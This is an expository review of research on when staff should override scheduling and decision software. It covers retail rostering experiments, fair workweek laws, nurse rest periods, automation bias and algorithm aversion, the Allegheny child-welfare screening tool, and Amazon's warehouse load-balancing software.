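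Overrides seem to help more where data are thin. Both car-parts experiments point that way, and so does the study of stocking decisions that its researchers described in FM magazine. In that study, managers improved on the model's recommendations for new products and products with volatile demand. But all of this evidence comes from a single trade, and nobody has shown that the same holds for rosters, although the account of store managers responding to local promotions is consistent with it.

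Staff may override well in unusual cases and still override far too often in ordinary ones. The managers in the FM magazine study overrode the model in about 48% of decisions. They were probably wrong to do so in 38% of all decisions, or nearly four out of five overrides, and right in about 10%. In another 10% of decisions, they followed the model when they could possibly have improved on it.

Managers were also only slightly more likely to override the model where they had an advantage over it. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new product than for a five-year-old one. If managers overrode the model on 48% of the older products, they would have overridden it on about 50% of the new ones. The retailer could probably have gained more by getting managers to stop overriding the model on older products than by giving them more freedom with new ones.

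The losses at least partly fit the idea that overrides do worst in routine work. Mature car parts have long sales histories, and radiologists read one scan after another with little to gain from a different order. The children's hospital is an exception, because departures from the routine there helped with well-defined diagnoses but not with highly complex ones. If human judgment were most valuable in the hardest cases, the pattern would be reversed. Perhaps a doctor can more easily tell when a simple case suits a colleague. Seeing the usual specialist may also matter more in complex cases.

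Pressure from interested parties can lead managers with good judgment to make bad decisions. In the stocking study, managers tended to follow the wishes of independent store owners. They were no more likely to override the model for those stores than for company-owned ones, but their overrides went in a different direction, so a count of overrides would have missed the problem. A hospital could check for a similar problem by comparing the direction of roster changes, for instance whether managers under pressure to save money mostly remove nurses while others mostly add them.

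Visible faults in the software's output are another useful cue for overriding it. The special issue's *Introduction* describes a field experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The combination did better than either alone in all four versions of the test. The gain was largest when evaluators noticed contradictions in the algorithm's output and overrode it for that reason. A charge nurse might similarly notice, without any private information, that a roster sends an experienced nurse to a quiet ward and leaves a busy one with trainees.

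Given these findings, a retailer could reasonably allow overrides for new products and restrict them for old ones. The same policy would be risky for rosters. A ward with ten years of data may have excellent forecasts, but a nurse there can still come to work on an ordinary day without having slept. Allowing overrides only in new or unusual conditions would prevent many mistaken changes to the forecast, but it would also stop the charge nurse from sending the tired nurse home.

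## Do schedules that protect workers cost the employer performance?

Steadier schedules don't seem to have hurt shops' performance much, and in a randomized experiment they raised sales. Longer rest between shifts reduced sick leave in hospitals, but the evidence on how it affects patients is mixed.

Most of these studies measure whole schedules rather than individual overrides. They are relevant because few studies isolate overrides made for workers' welfare, and managers who make such overrides usually move the roster toward more rest, steadier hours or safer staffing levels. If schedules with those features hurt performance, the overrides probably would too. The comparison is inexact because a company that plans steady shifts from the start avoids the disruption of changing a roster late.

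### The experiment at Gap

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, by Williams, Lambert and colleagues, describes an experiment in 28 stores of the clothing chain Gap around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Just before the experiment, Gap told all its US stores to post schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, tentative shifts that a store may cancel a few hours before they start. Nine control stores made only these two changes.

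The other 19 stores also adopted five new practices. An app let employees swap shifts without going through a manager. Managers tried to use the same start and end times across the week, and to give each person similar days and hours from one week to the next. They offered some part-timers a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week. Gap also paid for extra staff at 13 of these stores, where an analysis suggested that more people on the sales floor would increase sales. Both groups had advance notice and no on-call shifts, so the difference between them doesn't include any benefit from those two changes.

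Gap's scheduling software kept producing schedules, but managers who adopted the new practices more often than not overrode some or all of its output. The experiment is therefore close to a test of overrides made to protect workers' welfare, although head office had approved these overrides in advance.

The published analysis, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, found that the new practices raised sales by 3.3% and cut labor by 1.8%, so productivity, or sales per hour of labor, rose by 5.1%. The analysis kept every store in its original group, whether or not the manager followed the practices.

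The earlier report by Williams and colleagues gave a larger figure, a 7% increase in median sales, worth about $2.9 million over 35 weeks. The published estimate is less than half as large and is safer to use.

### Why steadier schedules might raise sales

*Doing Well by Doing Good* attributes the gain to better execution in the stores, as employees put in more effort and faced fewer obstacles to working their planned hours. In interviews with Williams and colleagues, some managers said that people arrived on time more often because they could take the same bus every day. Others said that employees with regular shifts knew where the stock was and needed less supervision. One manager spent an hour and a half on the schedule, down from three or four hours.

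Experienced employees also became less likely to leave, although overall turnover didn't change. Keeping them may have helped sales, but the experiment can't separate this effect from the other explanations.

Steadier shifts could leave a retailer with too few people on busy days and too many on quiet ones, but they should do little harm where the variation in hours doesn't help customers. At Gap, changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours, and managers blamed much of the rest on head office. At one store, a shipment expected to contain 250 boxes contained 11. Staff at another worked 70 hours preparing for an executive visit that never happened.

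The schedules changed less than you would expect from the list of practices. Employees started or finished at least 15 minutes off the posted schedule on 41% of shifts under the new practices, compared with 46% otherwise. Managers also dealt with some of the disruption themselves. One said she couldn't ask her staff to come in at 2 a.m., so she did the work herself.

The drop in labor is also less welcome to workers than to Gap. About half of the part-timers who answered a survey wanted more hours, but in the second quarter of 2016 employees in the stores with the new practices worked 90 minutes less per week than those in the control stores. Some may have willingly given up shifts through the app, but the others earned less in exchange for a steadier schedule.

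### How far to trust the Gap result

The stores adopted the practices together, so nobody can tell which ones worked. The extra staffing is the biggest worry, because adding salespeople at busy times could raise sales even if schedules stayed erratic. It cost about $31,200, which would buy 3,120 hours at an assumed wage of $10 an hour. With average sales of $125 per hour of labor, those hours would bring in $390,000, or about 13% of the $2.9 million in the early estimate. The share would be closer to 30% if the true gain were 3.3% rather than 7%, and higher still if the extra staff worked unusually valuable hours. Extra staffing could therefore explain a good part of the increase in sales, but probably not most of it.

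With only nine control stores, one unusual store can also shift the average noticeably. Three of the 19 stores with the new practices had helped develop them and were placed in that group without random assignment. Managers volunteered to take part, and only two declined. Gap helped fund the study, though that doesn't necessarily mean it wanted the new practices to succeed.

### Consistent hours at the checkout

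In *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity*, Lu, Du and Peng (2022) studied consistency, one element of the Gap bundle, separately and distinguished it from predictability. A cashier who learns two weeks ahead that she will work Monday morning, Thursday night and Sunday afternoon has a predictable schedule but not a consistent one.

The researchers used scanner records of more than 1.2 million shopping baskets from a local grocery chain to measure how many items each of 126 cashiers processed per second. They also measured how closely each hour of work matched the hours of the day and the days of the week that the cashier had worked before. They adjusted for differences between cashiers, checkouts, dates and hours, and for how busy the store was, so the result wouldn't arise simply because faster cashiers had more regular schedules.

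Consistent hours of the day increased cashiers' speed by 0.95% on average, and consistent days of the week by 1.63%. Among cashiers hired during the study, the gains were 3.39% and 7.93%. If a cashier spends six hours of a shift scanning, a 1.63% gain saves about six minutes and a 7.93% gain about 26. The store benefits only if there is a queue or other work to fill that time, since waiting for the next customer doesn't increase sales.

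These schedules were not assigned at random. A manager might give a new cashier regular days just as she is getting better at the job, although the researchers also adjusted for changes in each cashier's productivity. If the result is right, many stores give better schedules to the wrong employees. Managers often use them to reward long service, and experienced employees at Gap got the largest reductions in instability, but new cashiers gained the most at the grocery chain.

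### Why workers leave, store by store

Better schedules could also save an employer money by reducing turnover. *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn* (Gallino and Apaolaza, 2026) analyzed 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million people at 20 American retail chains. Retailers that gave two or three weeks' notice of schedules lost about 5% of their workers a month, while those that gave less than a week lost 7% to 8%. If the risk of leaving were the same every month, 54% of workers would remain after a year at a monthly rate of 5%, compared with about 39% at 7.5%.

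Exceptions were common. One retailer with 12 days' notice lost fewer than 4% of its staff a month, while another with similar notice lost nearly twice as many. Chains that gave ample notice and approved most requests for schedule changes had almost half the turnover of less flexible ones, yet the chain with the lowest turnover approved only two thirds of requests. Approving a request is often effectively a welfare override, but the records can't show whether it kept anyone in the job, because chains that approve more requests may also pay better.

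To find out which features mattered where, Gallino and Apaolaza used a method called LASSO on 166 measures of scheduling. It chooses a weight b for each measure so as to minimize

prediction error + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₁₆₆|),

where λ sets the size of the penalty for using large weights. The penalty reduces many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of useful predictors. They ran this separately for each company, for its operations in each state and for different groups of workers.

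The predictors of turnover varied among the retailers. Short rests and fatigue predicted quitting in busy grocery and convenience stores, while fairness and consistency mattered more in fashion and cosmetics. Part-time and newer workers were more sensitive to short rests, long runs of workdays and unstable start times. At two of the retailers, scheduling had almost no effect on turnover.

The method itself may have produced some of this variety. People who often close a store at night and open it the next morning also have short rests, so the two measures carry nearly the same information. LASSO tends to keep one of two such measures and drop the other, and which one it keeps can depend on chance. Two states with the same problem could therefore get different lists. The broad contrasts between types of store are more believable than the small differences between neighboring regions.

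Gallino and Apaolaza conclude that uniform scheduling policies rarely produce uniform results, and that local managers should decide how to apply the data. They argue that only a manager knows which employees want the extra hours and which are overworked. This is a good argument against expecting the same financial return from one policy everywhere, but a weaker one against minimum standards, because turnover is a poor measure of harm. A worker who can't afford to quit may stay in a job that leaves six hours for sleep, and a model that predicts quitting would not flag that schedule. A company could reasonably set a minimum rest period for everyone and let managers vary other parts of the schedule.

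### A law on notice in Los Angeles

Los Angeles introduced such minimum standards for large retailers in April 2023. According to an appendix to Kwon and Raman's study of the law, employers must post schedules 14 days ahead. If the employer then moves a shift or adds more than 15 minutes to it, the worker gets an extra hour's pay, and if the employer cuts hours, the worker gets half pay for them. A shift that starts less than ten hours after the worker's last one ended requires the worker's written consent and pays time and a half.

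The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. law aims to make retail workers’ schedules more predictable* (2024) describes the schedule of Angelica Belmont, who worked at a CVS pharmacy. She often had to close the store at 10 p.m. and open it at 6 a.m. Managers also called her in with a few hours' notice, so she had to scramble to find someone to collect her three children from school. She said her family's life became more stable after the law took effect.

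Kwon and Raman's *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* uses records from seven retail chains to compare changes at Los Angeles stores with changes at stores elsewhere. Notice rose by about 1.3 days per shift, and the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%. Start times and weekly hours became no more consistent. Kwon and Raman found no evidence that turnover rose or that employers cut hours, hired fewer people, used more part-timers or opened their stores for less time.

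These results don't settle whether the law cost employers money, because the study didn't measure sales, productivity or profit. Only 175 of the roughly 21,000 stores in the data were in Los Angeles. Kwon has done paid consulting for some of the retailers' suppliers, but not for the retailers.

All seven chains used the same AI scheduling tool, which usually produced schedules three or four weeks ahead, and none of them changed the tool in response to the law. Much of the short notice therefore came from managers' later edits. In one of Kwon and Raman's checks, doubling the number of edits was associated with about 9% less notice. This is partly a result of how they measured notice, which they counted from the last time anyone changed a shift. But it also points to a real conflict, since a late override that gives one worker a rest may give another a shift at short notice.

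The law requires employers to pay extra for some of these overrides. Suppose a cashier earns $18 an hour, and on Friday her manager extends her Saturday shift by two hours so that a colleague doesn't have to close alone. The store pays her $36 for the added hours and another $18 for the change. If the manager instead cuts three hours from her shift because she looks exhausted, the store owes her half of the $54 she would have earned, or $27. If she asks to leave early herself, the store owes her nothing extra.

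Business groups opposed the law because they expected it to reduce flexibility for workers as well as employers. The exemption for changes that workers request should limit that loss, but it also gives managers a reason to present their own changes as workers' requests. Kwon and Raman couldn't tell from the records who had asked for a change, whether employers paid the premiums, or whether workers lost flexibility they valued.

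A wider study, *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026), is more favorable to such laws. It surveyed workers in several jurisdictions and found more notice, more rest between shifts and fewer last-minute changes. It found no sign that employers made jobs worse in other ways to compensate. The effects varied a lot from place to place, which the researchers think suggests that local enforcement matters.

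### Why employers keep short-notice scheduling

*The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work* (Farkas, 2025) uses payroll records from thousands of small shops, restaurants and cafés to help explain why employers don't adopt steady schedules on their own, even if those schedules pay for themselves. On rainy days, the gap between scheduled and actual hours grew by 4% to 35%. After large increases in the minimum wage, the gap widened by about 45 minutes a week, and schedules became even more sensitive to the weather.

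This suggests that small employers value being able to adjust hours at the last minute, especially when labor is expensive. A café that sends two people home on a wet afternoon saves their wages that day. The cost of a resentful or departing employee comes later and is harder to trace. The owner may be overlooking that cost, or may have judged correctly that it is smaller than the saving. The Gap result doesn't show which is true for a business with six employees, where one idle person is a large share of the payroll.

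### Canceled shifts and distress

Sales figures leave out the effect on workers who go home early. Equitable Growth's *New research shows links between the quality of U.S. retail workers’ schedules* summarizes a survey by Schneider and Harknett of people who worked for the 80 largest American retailers. After adjusting for differences between workers and their jobs, the researchers estimated a 65% chance of psychological distress for someone who had had a shift canceled, compared with 45% for someone who had not. About 14% of workers had had a shift canceled in the previous month. The estimated chance of sleeping badly was 75% for workers who had closed a store and then opened it the next day, compared with 67% for those who had not.

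The survey can't show that the cancellations caused the distress. Managers may cancel the shifts of people who are already struggling, and a store in trouble may both cancel shifts and make its workers anxious. A canceled shift also means lost pay, which may explain some of the distress. Still, a gap of 20 percentage points is large. Equitable Growth, which supports research on inequality, also helped fund the Gap experiment.

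### Rest between hospital shifts

The best evidence on rest comes from a randomized trial at a Norwegian university hospital. In *Shift Schedule With Fewer Short Daily Rest Periods and Sickness Absence*, Djupedal, Harris and colleagues (2025) assigned 66 units either to keep their usual rosters for six months or to remove as many short rests as possible. A short rest is a gap of less than 11 hours between shifts, typically between an evening shift and a morning one. Units trying to remove short rests could only halve the number because of staffing gaps and late changes. The main analysis covered 811 nurses and other care workers who worked at least 80% of full-time hours. The table gives averages per worker, with short rests counted over the six months and sick days over the last five of those months.

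| Units | Short rests, year before | Short rests, trial | Sick days, year before | Sick days, trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer short rests | 18.0 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Usual rosters | 18.3 | 17.5 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

Sick leave rose in both groups during the pandemic, but much less where staff had more rest. The ratio of the two increases is

(4.5 / 3.9) / (5.4 / 2.6) = 0.56,

which is a relative reduction of 44%. Much of this comes from the groups' different starting points. During the trial itself, the units with more rest had only 17% fewer sick days than the others. If they had simply had a bad year before the trial, 44% overstates the benefit, although Djupedal and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for each worker's earlier absence.

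They valued the reduction at about $213,600 over five months for the 344 workers with the new rosters, or roughly $620 each. This estimate measures the gain to society, not savings in the hospital's budget, and assumes that the new rosters cost nothing extra to run.

Staff who had more rest between shifts were less likely to report sleep problems, but more likely to say that their schedule was unfavorable, that swapping shifts was harder and that continuity of care had suffered. An evening shift followed by a morning one lets a nurse see the same patients again and can free up a longer run of days off. Most people in both groups reported no such problems, and the trial didn't measure patient outcomes.

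Evidence from Finland also suggests that these schedules benefit staff health. *Evaluating quick return restrictions on sickness absence in healthcare employees* (Turunen, Karhula and colleagues, 2025) found that a legal change reduced short rests between shifts and that sick leave then rose less than it otherwise would have. *The association between the use of shift schedule evaluation tool*, also from Finland, studied software that checks rosters against recommendations on working hours. City health workers had fewer injuries where planners used the software, but there was no such reduction in hospital districts, where planners spent less time on the checks.

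### Long shifts and patients

Some of the strongest evidence on how work schedules affect patients concerns doctors. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*, a review of research on working hours, describes a randomized study of trainee doctors in critical care units. Those on the traditional schedule of very long shifts slept 5.8 hours less per week and made 35.9% more serious medical errors than those on shorter hours. Nurses seldom work shifts that long, so shortening theirs may have a smaller effect.

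Most studies of nurses compare 12-hour shifts with shorter ones that hospitals were already using. *Nurses' 12-hour shifts and missed or delayed vital signs observations* (Dall'Ora, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) used records from 32 general wards rather than nurses' own reports. Vital signs checks were more likely to be late when healthcare assistants were working shifts of 12 hours or more. A late check doesn't always harm the patient, but it can mean staff take longer to notice that the patient is getting worse.

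In *Nursing 12-Hour Shifts and Patient Incidents in Mental Health and Community Hospitals*, Dall'Ora, Ejebu and colleagues (2023) counted incidents such as falls, self-injury and violence on 49 English wards over three years. The overall incident rate rose slightly as the share of long shifts increased, then sharply once that share passed 70%. Falls and medication problems were not significantly linked to the share of long shifts. Violence against staff was least common when 60% to 70% of shifts were long, perhaps because nurses who cope well with long shifts had chosen them.

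One ward's rate of violence against staff was more than 20 times the average elsewhere. When the researchers left that ward out, the harmful effect of very high shares of long shifts disappeared for total incidents and for violence. Both long shifts and incidents also became more common over the three years, possibly for unrelated reasons. The study therefore gives only weak support for limiting long shifts to protect patients.

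Staying late may matter more for the quality of care than the planned length of a shift. In *Cross-sectional examination of the association between shift length and hospital nurses*, a survey of about 2,500 English nurses, 21.1% of those on shifts of 12 hours or more rated the quality of care as poor, compared with 15.9% of those on shifts of up to eight hours. The gap was wider between nurses who had worked beyond their contracted hours and those who hadn't, at 22.5% and 15.7%. Those who stayed late also left more care undone, an average of 4.67 tasks compared with 3.24. A bad day on the ward could cause both the overtime and the unfinished work, so sending everyone home on time wouldn't necessarily close the gap. But when a charge nurse refuses to keep a tired colleague late, the ward probably loses less good care than the number of hours would suggest.

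## Can staff tell bad recommendations from good ones?

Staff can recognize many bad recommendations, but how many depends on how obvious the error is and what else they know. In a simulated labor ward, nurses rejected almost nine out of ten bad recommendations and accepted almost nine out of ten good ones. Workers at a real child-welfare hotline also followed a faulty tool less often when its score was wrong, but they were less selective than the nurses. In forecasting experiments, people often abandoned a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, or averaged its answer with their own when they should have relied on one or the other.

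### Planted errors on a simulated labor ward

On a labor ward, a resource nurse decides which bed each patient gets and which nurse looks after her. Gombolay and colleagues built a program that learned to make these decisions from experts' examples. Seven resource nurses made about 3,000 decisions in a computer simulation of a Boston hospital's labor ward. Each time an expert chose an assignment, the program compared it with the assignments the expert could have chosen instead. From these pairs it learned to predict which of any two assignments an expert would prefer. It then gives each possible assignment i a score

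S(i) = Σ f(i, j),

where f(i, j) is 1 if the program predicts that an expert would prefer i to j, and 0 otherwise. The sum covers all the alternatives j, so the score is the number of alternatives that i beats. The program recommends the assignment with the highest score.

The researchers produced bad advice by making the program recommend the assignment with the lowest score. That assignment could be impossible, such as putting a patient in an occupied room, so for some of the bad advice they removed the impossible options first.

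Fifteen labor nurses who had not helped to train the program then played the simulation twice, once with good advice and once with bad. Whenever a patient arrived, the program suggested a ward, a bed and a nurse, and the player accepted the recommendation or chose something else. The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations (88.4%) and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones (88.2%).

Some of the supposedly good recommendations had faults. The researchers didn't know when they built the program that one room on the ward had cardiac monitoring equipment, so it sometimes recommended a less suitable room for patients with heart conditions. Nurses who rejected that advice were using private information to protect a patient, as staff often do in welfare overrides. But the experiment counted acceptances and rejections without recording the reasons for them.

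### Why the simulation may flatter the nurses

The bad advice was about as bad as the program could make it. Suppose three nurses can take a new patient, and they already have zero, one and two patients. If experts prefer the least busy nurse, the options score 2, 1 and 0, and the bad advice picks the nurse with two patients. When working software makes a mistake, it is more likely to pick the nurse with one patient, which is harder to spot.

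The advice in each round was also either all good or all bad, so a nurse who noticed two absurd recommendations could reject the rest without thinking much about each one.

A "good" recommendation was whatever the expert nurses would have done, so the experiment couldn't detect mistakes that nurses tend to share. A physician who later tried a robot version of the system said that some hospitals give the next patient to a junior nurse and let senior nurses keep just one patient. If the experts had assigned patients this way, the program would have learned it, and other nurses might have accepted the advice as normal.

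The robot comes from a larger experiment in the same project. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes how 24 nurses and doctors responded to 829 suggestions, some given by a robot and some by a computer. Overall results were almost the same for both, but participants made more mistakes when the quality of the computer's advice changed. After two rounds of good advice, they accepted 9 of the computer's 51 bad suggestions, while participants who had started with bad advice accepted 4 of 60 in their second round. These numbers are small, and the difference would not be significant at the usual threshold on a two-sided test. Participants also seemed to adjust quickly, since those who received the computer's bad advice one round later accepted only 3 of 55 suggestions.

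Half the advice in these experiments was bad, far more than would be tolerable in working software. Suppose that only 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are bad, and that nurses are exactly as accurate as the 15 in the first experiment. They would reject about 18 of the bad recommendations but also about 114 good ones, so 87% of their overrides would be mistakes. The overrides would still do more good than harm if a bad recommendation did at least six and a half times as much damage as an unnecessary override. That is plausible if the patient needs cardiac monitoring, but less so if the patient would only get a room farther down the corridor.

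### A glitch at a child-welfare hotline

Workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to overrule it. The tool isn't scheduling software, but overruling it can protect a child or spare a family an unnecessary investigation.

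After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, faulty database queries turned some of its inputs into zeros. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

The glitch created a natural experiment by showing workers false scores about real children, which researchers couldn't ethically have done on purpose. It produced reports that had the same score on the screen but different correct scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. If they had followed the screen blindly, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate.

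The workers also knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records on the family, which still contained the correct history. They had learned to read those records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. The same question applies to a ward manager who has only edited a program's rosters and never built a roster from scratch.

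The pattern doesn't prove that workers noticed the errors, because a worker who ignored the score and read the files would also have investigated more of the reports whose scores were too low. But the workers did not ignore the tool altogether. Of the reports that belonged in the mandatory category, they investigated 58% before the county introduced the tool and 71% afterwards.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They overruled the tool by not investigating 43% of the reports that it labeled mandatory only because of the glitch, compared with 34% of all the reports that it labeled mandatory. They were much less able to tell bad recommendations from good ones than staff in the labor-ward simulation, although the comparison is rough because a worker could have a good reason to overrule even a correct score. The score measures only risk, and the worker might know, for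 example, that the same family was recently investigated.

The need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of this difference, and so may the fact that missing a case of abuse is worse than making an unnecessary visit. Judges in Maryland made the opposite kind of error, according to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. When sentencing recommendations for violent offenses were mistaken, the judges tended to follow those that were too lenient and discount those that were too harsh. A ward manager under pressure over costs might similarly notice a roster with too many nurses sooner than one with too few.

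Later investigations suggest that the hotline workers chose well. Among the reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that workers sent for investigation, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. But investigators never visited the families whose reports the workers had screened out, so these figures don't show how many serious cases the workers missed.

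### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A manager might miss that a nurse has no break because the roster program shows no warning. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a dispatcher sends an ambulance along the recommended route after a crew has reported the road closed.

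Both errors can occur even when the machine is visibly failing. Gombolay and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which a robot guided people out of a mock building fire. Everyone followed the robot, even when it malfunctioned or led them along unsafe routes. But those people were in an unfamiliar emergency, while a charge nurse usually knows her own ward.

Algorithm aversion leads to the opposite mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were, some saw a statistical model's results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students,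 at a dollar for each prediction close to the truth.

The model was more accurate than the people. Yet participants who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat a human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

In that experiment, rejecting the model was clearly a mistake, because the participants had no information that it lacked. Staff who reject scheduling software may have better reasons. If a roster program has twice given someone a late shift followed by an early one, it probably has no rule against doing so, and a manager is right to expect it to happen again. That justifies checking rosters for this fault, but it is a poor reason to distrust the program's forecast of patient numbers.

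Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. They cite earlier experiments in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system", even after seeing the system err.

The kind of task may help explain the conflicting results. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias mostly concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, as when a pilot checks an instrument. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions about the future, where even the best model makes mistakes. Scheduling involves both kinds of task. The same manager could therefore trust the forecast too little because it was wrong last Sunday, and trust the finished roster too much to check it for missed breaks.

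### Splitting the difference

People who neither accept nor reject a recommendation often compromise. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call one version of this "naïve advice weighting". A person makes an estimate h, sees the algorithm's estimate a, and settles on

wa + (1 − w)h,

with the same weight w every time, whether or not they know something that the algorithm doesn't.

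Suppose a clinic's software expects 24 patients on Mondays and is usually right, while the manager tends to guess 30. One Monday she learns that a neighboring clinic has closed and that 12 of its patients will come, so she raises her guess to 42. The table shows what happens if she averages her guess with the software's.

| Monday | Software | Manager's guess | Average | Patients who come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
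| Ordinary | 24 | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Neighboring clinic closed | 24 | 42 | 33 | 36 |

Her average is three too high on the ordinary Monday and three too low on the unusual one. No single weight is right for both, because her own guess should get no weight on the ordinary Monday and a weight of two thirds on the unusual one. She would do better to start from the software's 24 and add only the patients she knows are coming that the software hasn't counted, which gives 24 and 36. Discounting an uncertain impression can make sense, as the earlier example of noisy judgment showed, but she has no reason to count only half of the 12 patients she knows are coming.

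In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm a constant weight, so they followed it too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This tendency increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which facts the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it combined those facts. In a third, encouraging participants to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information cut the error by 34%.

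Compromise can make even less sense in a roster than in a forecast. If the software puts Ana on a 12-hour night shift and the charge nurse thinks Ana is too tired to work, giving her six hours may be bad for both Ana and the ward.

### Errors with an AI label

What people call the software also affects how they respond to its mistakes. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and a field study, with about 575,000 observations, of a multinational retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. In both the laboratory and the field, people responded more strongly to poor forecasts when the forecasts came from AI. The researchers think people expect more of AI and are therefore more disappointed when it fails.

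McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report in their published article that the AI label alone made no significant difference in the laboratory. At the retailer, planners generally made larger adjustments to the AI forecasts. The laboratory result is better evidence about the label, because the retailer changed the system along with the label, and planners may have adjusted more since the new system was unfamiliar.

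A stronger reaction can make a forecast more accurate. If a forecast is ten units too high and planners used to take off four, taking off seven is an improvement. The planners generally moved forecasts in the right direction and made smaller changes as the algorithm improved, so they were responding to its performance as well as to its name. The study concerned demand forecasts and did not measure anyone's welfare. Still, managers at a hospital that advertises its roster program as AI could change rosters more drastically after one bad week than they would have with the old program.

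### Workload and time pressure

There seems to be little direct evidence on how workload affects overrides of scheduling software. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies, many in aviation and medicine, that suggest complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on decision aids. They also cite evidence that having to answer to others for a decision reduces automation bias.

People under pressure could also rely more on their own shortcuts. The Shanghai couriers favored nearby stops more strongly when they had many packages left. A busy dispatcher might similarly send the nearest ambulance out of habit, without considering the software's recommendation.

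How much time people need to spot a bad recommendation depends on the error. In the larger labor-ward experiment, participants received a suggestion about every 70 seconds and answered, on average, within two or three seconds of hearing it. They still caught most of the bad suggestions, because it takes little time to see that a room is occupied. The hotline workers had to compare a score with a family's records, which takes much longer.

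Checking a roster can mean reading it for problems or asking nurses about their shifts. HealthTrust's figure for HCA is three hours of a nurse leader's time for a monthly schedule. In a unit of 40 nurses who each work 13 shifts, that is about 21 seconds per shift. That may be enough time to notice that a nurse is working two nights in a row, but not to ask each nurse whether she can manage them.

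### When people discriminate well

People seem to be best at telling good recommendations from bad ones when they have independent information, can see the error, get feedback and have time to check. Independent information may matter most. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that professional radiologists did no better on average when given an AI's predictions, but did better when given contextual information that the AI lacked. Similarly, a manager who has spoken to the night staff has much more to check a roster against than one who sees only the roster program's output.

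People must also judge how good their information is. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and Moehring (2025), people gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. That policy would be risky for rosters, because a program's confidence in its forecast doesn't account for facts missing from its data, such as Ana's sleepless day.

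Errors are easiest to see when they break a rule everyone knows. Someone booked for two shifts at once will stand out on a roster, but a team of five with four people new to the ward may look normal unless the screen shows each person's experience.

Feedback helps only if people interpret it well. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants received feedback after every practice prediction, and seeing the model's mistakes made them choose worse. But the retailer's planners, who used their system for real work, learned to adjust it less as it improved. A demand planner eventually finds out how much the shop sold, but a charge nurse who sends Ana home never finds out how the night would have gone if Ana had stayed. The charge nurse may see the short-staffed ward struggle and conclude that the override was a mistake, even if keeping Ana would have been worse.

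## What decides whether staff can use an override in practice?

Staff can use an override if they have the time and system access to make the change and don't expect to suffer for it. A policy, job description or law may give them formal authority to change the software's decision, but their usable authority is limited to what they can change on an ordinary shift. For example, a charge nurse may be authorized to take a nurse off the night shift but be unable to do it because the only person who can edit the roster has gone home.

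The gap between being allowed to override the software and being able to in practice is hard to measure, because overrides that staff are afraid to make leave no record. A ward may have few overrides because its software is excellent or because its staff have given up. Most of the evidence therefore comes from leaked documents, interviews and fieldwork.

### Amazon's warehouse staffing software

In June and July 2026, Business Insider reported on software that Amazon was testing to move warehouse workers between tasks. Full Facility Load Balancing rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags people to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, according to a summary of the June report, Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Amazon's internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193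 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the projected savings seem to come almost entirely from paying for fewer hours of work. Amazon said the figures were inaccurate and came from hypothetical models.

The July report drew on planning documents and on Slack messages from earlier in the year. A detailed Chinese summary, IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), describes managers who ignored the software's recommendations or asked engineers to switch off its automatic controls. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked for it to be turned off at once and promised to explain later. After a few minutes, a product manager agreed to suspend it. Other managers wanted the head of each warehouse to be able to switch it off without asking.

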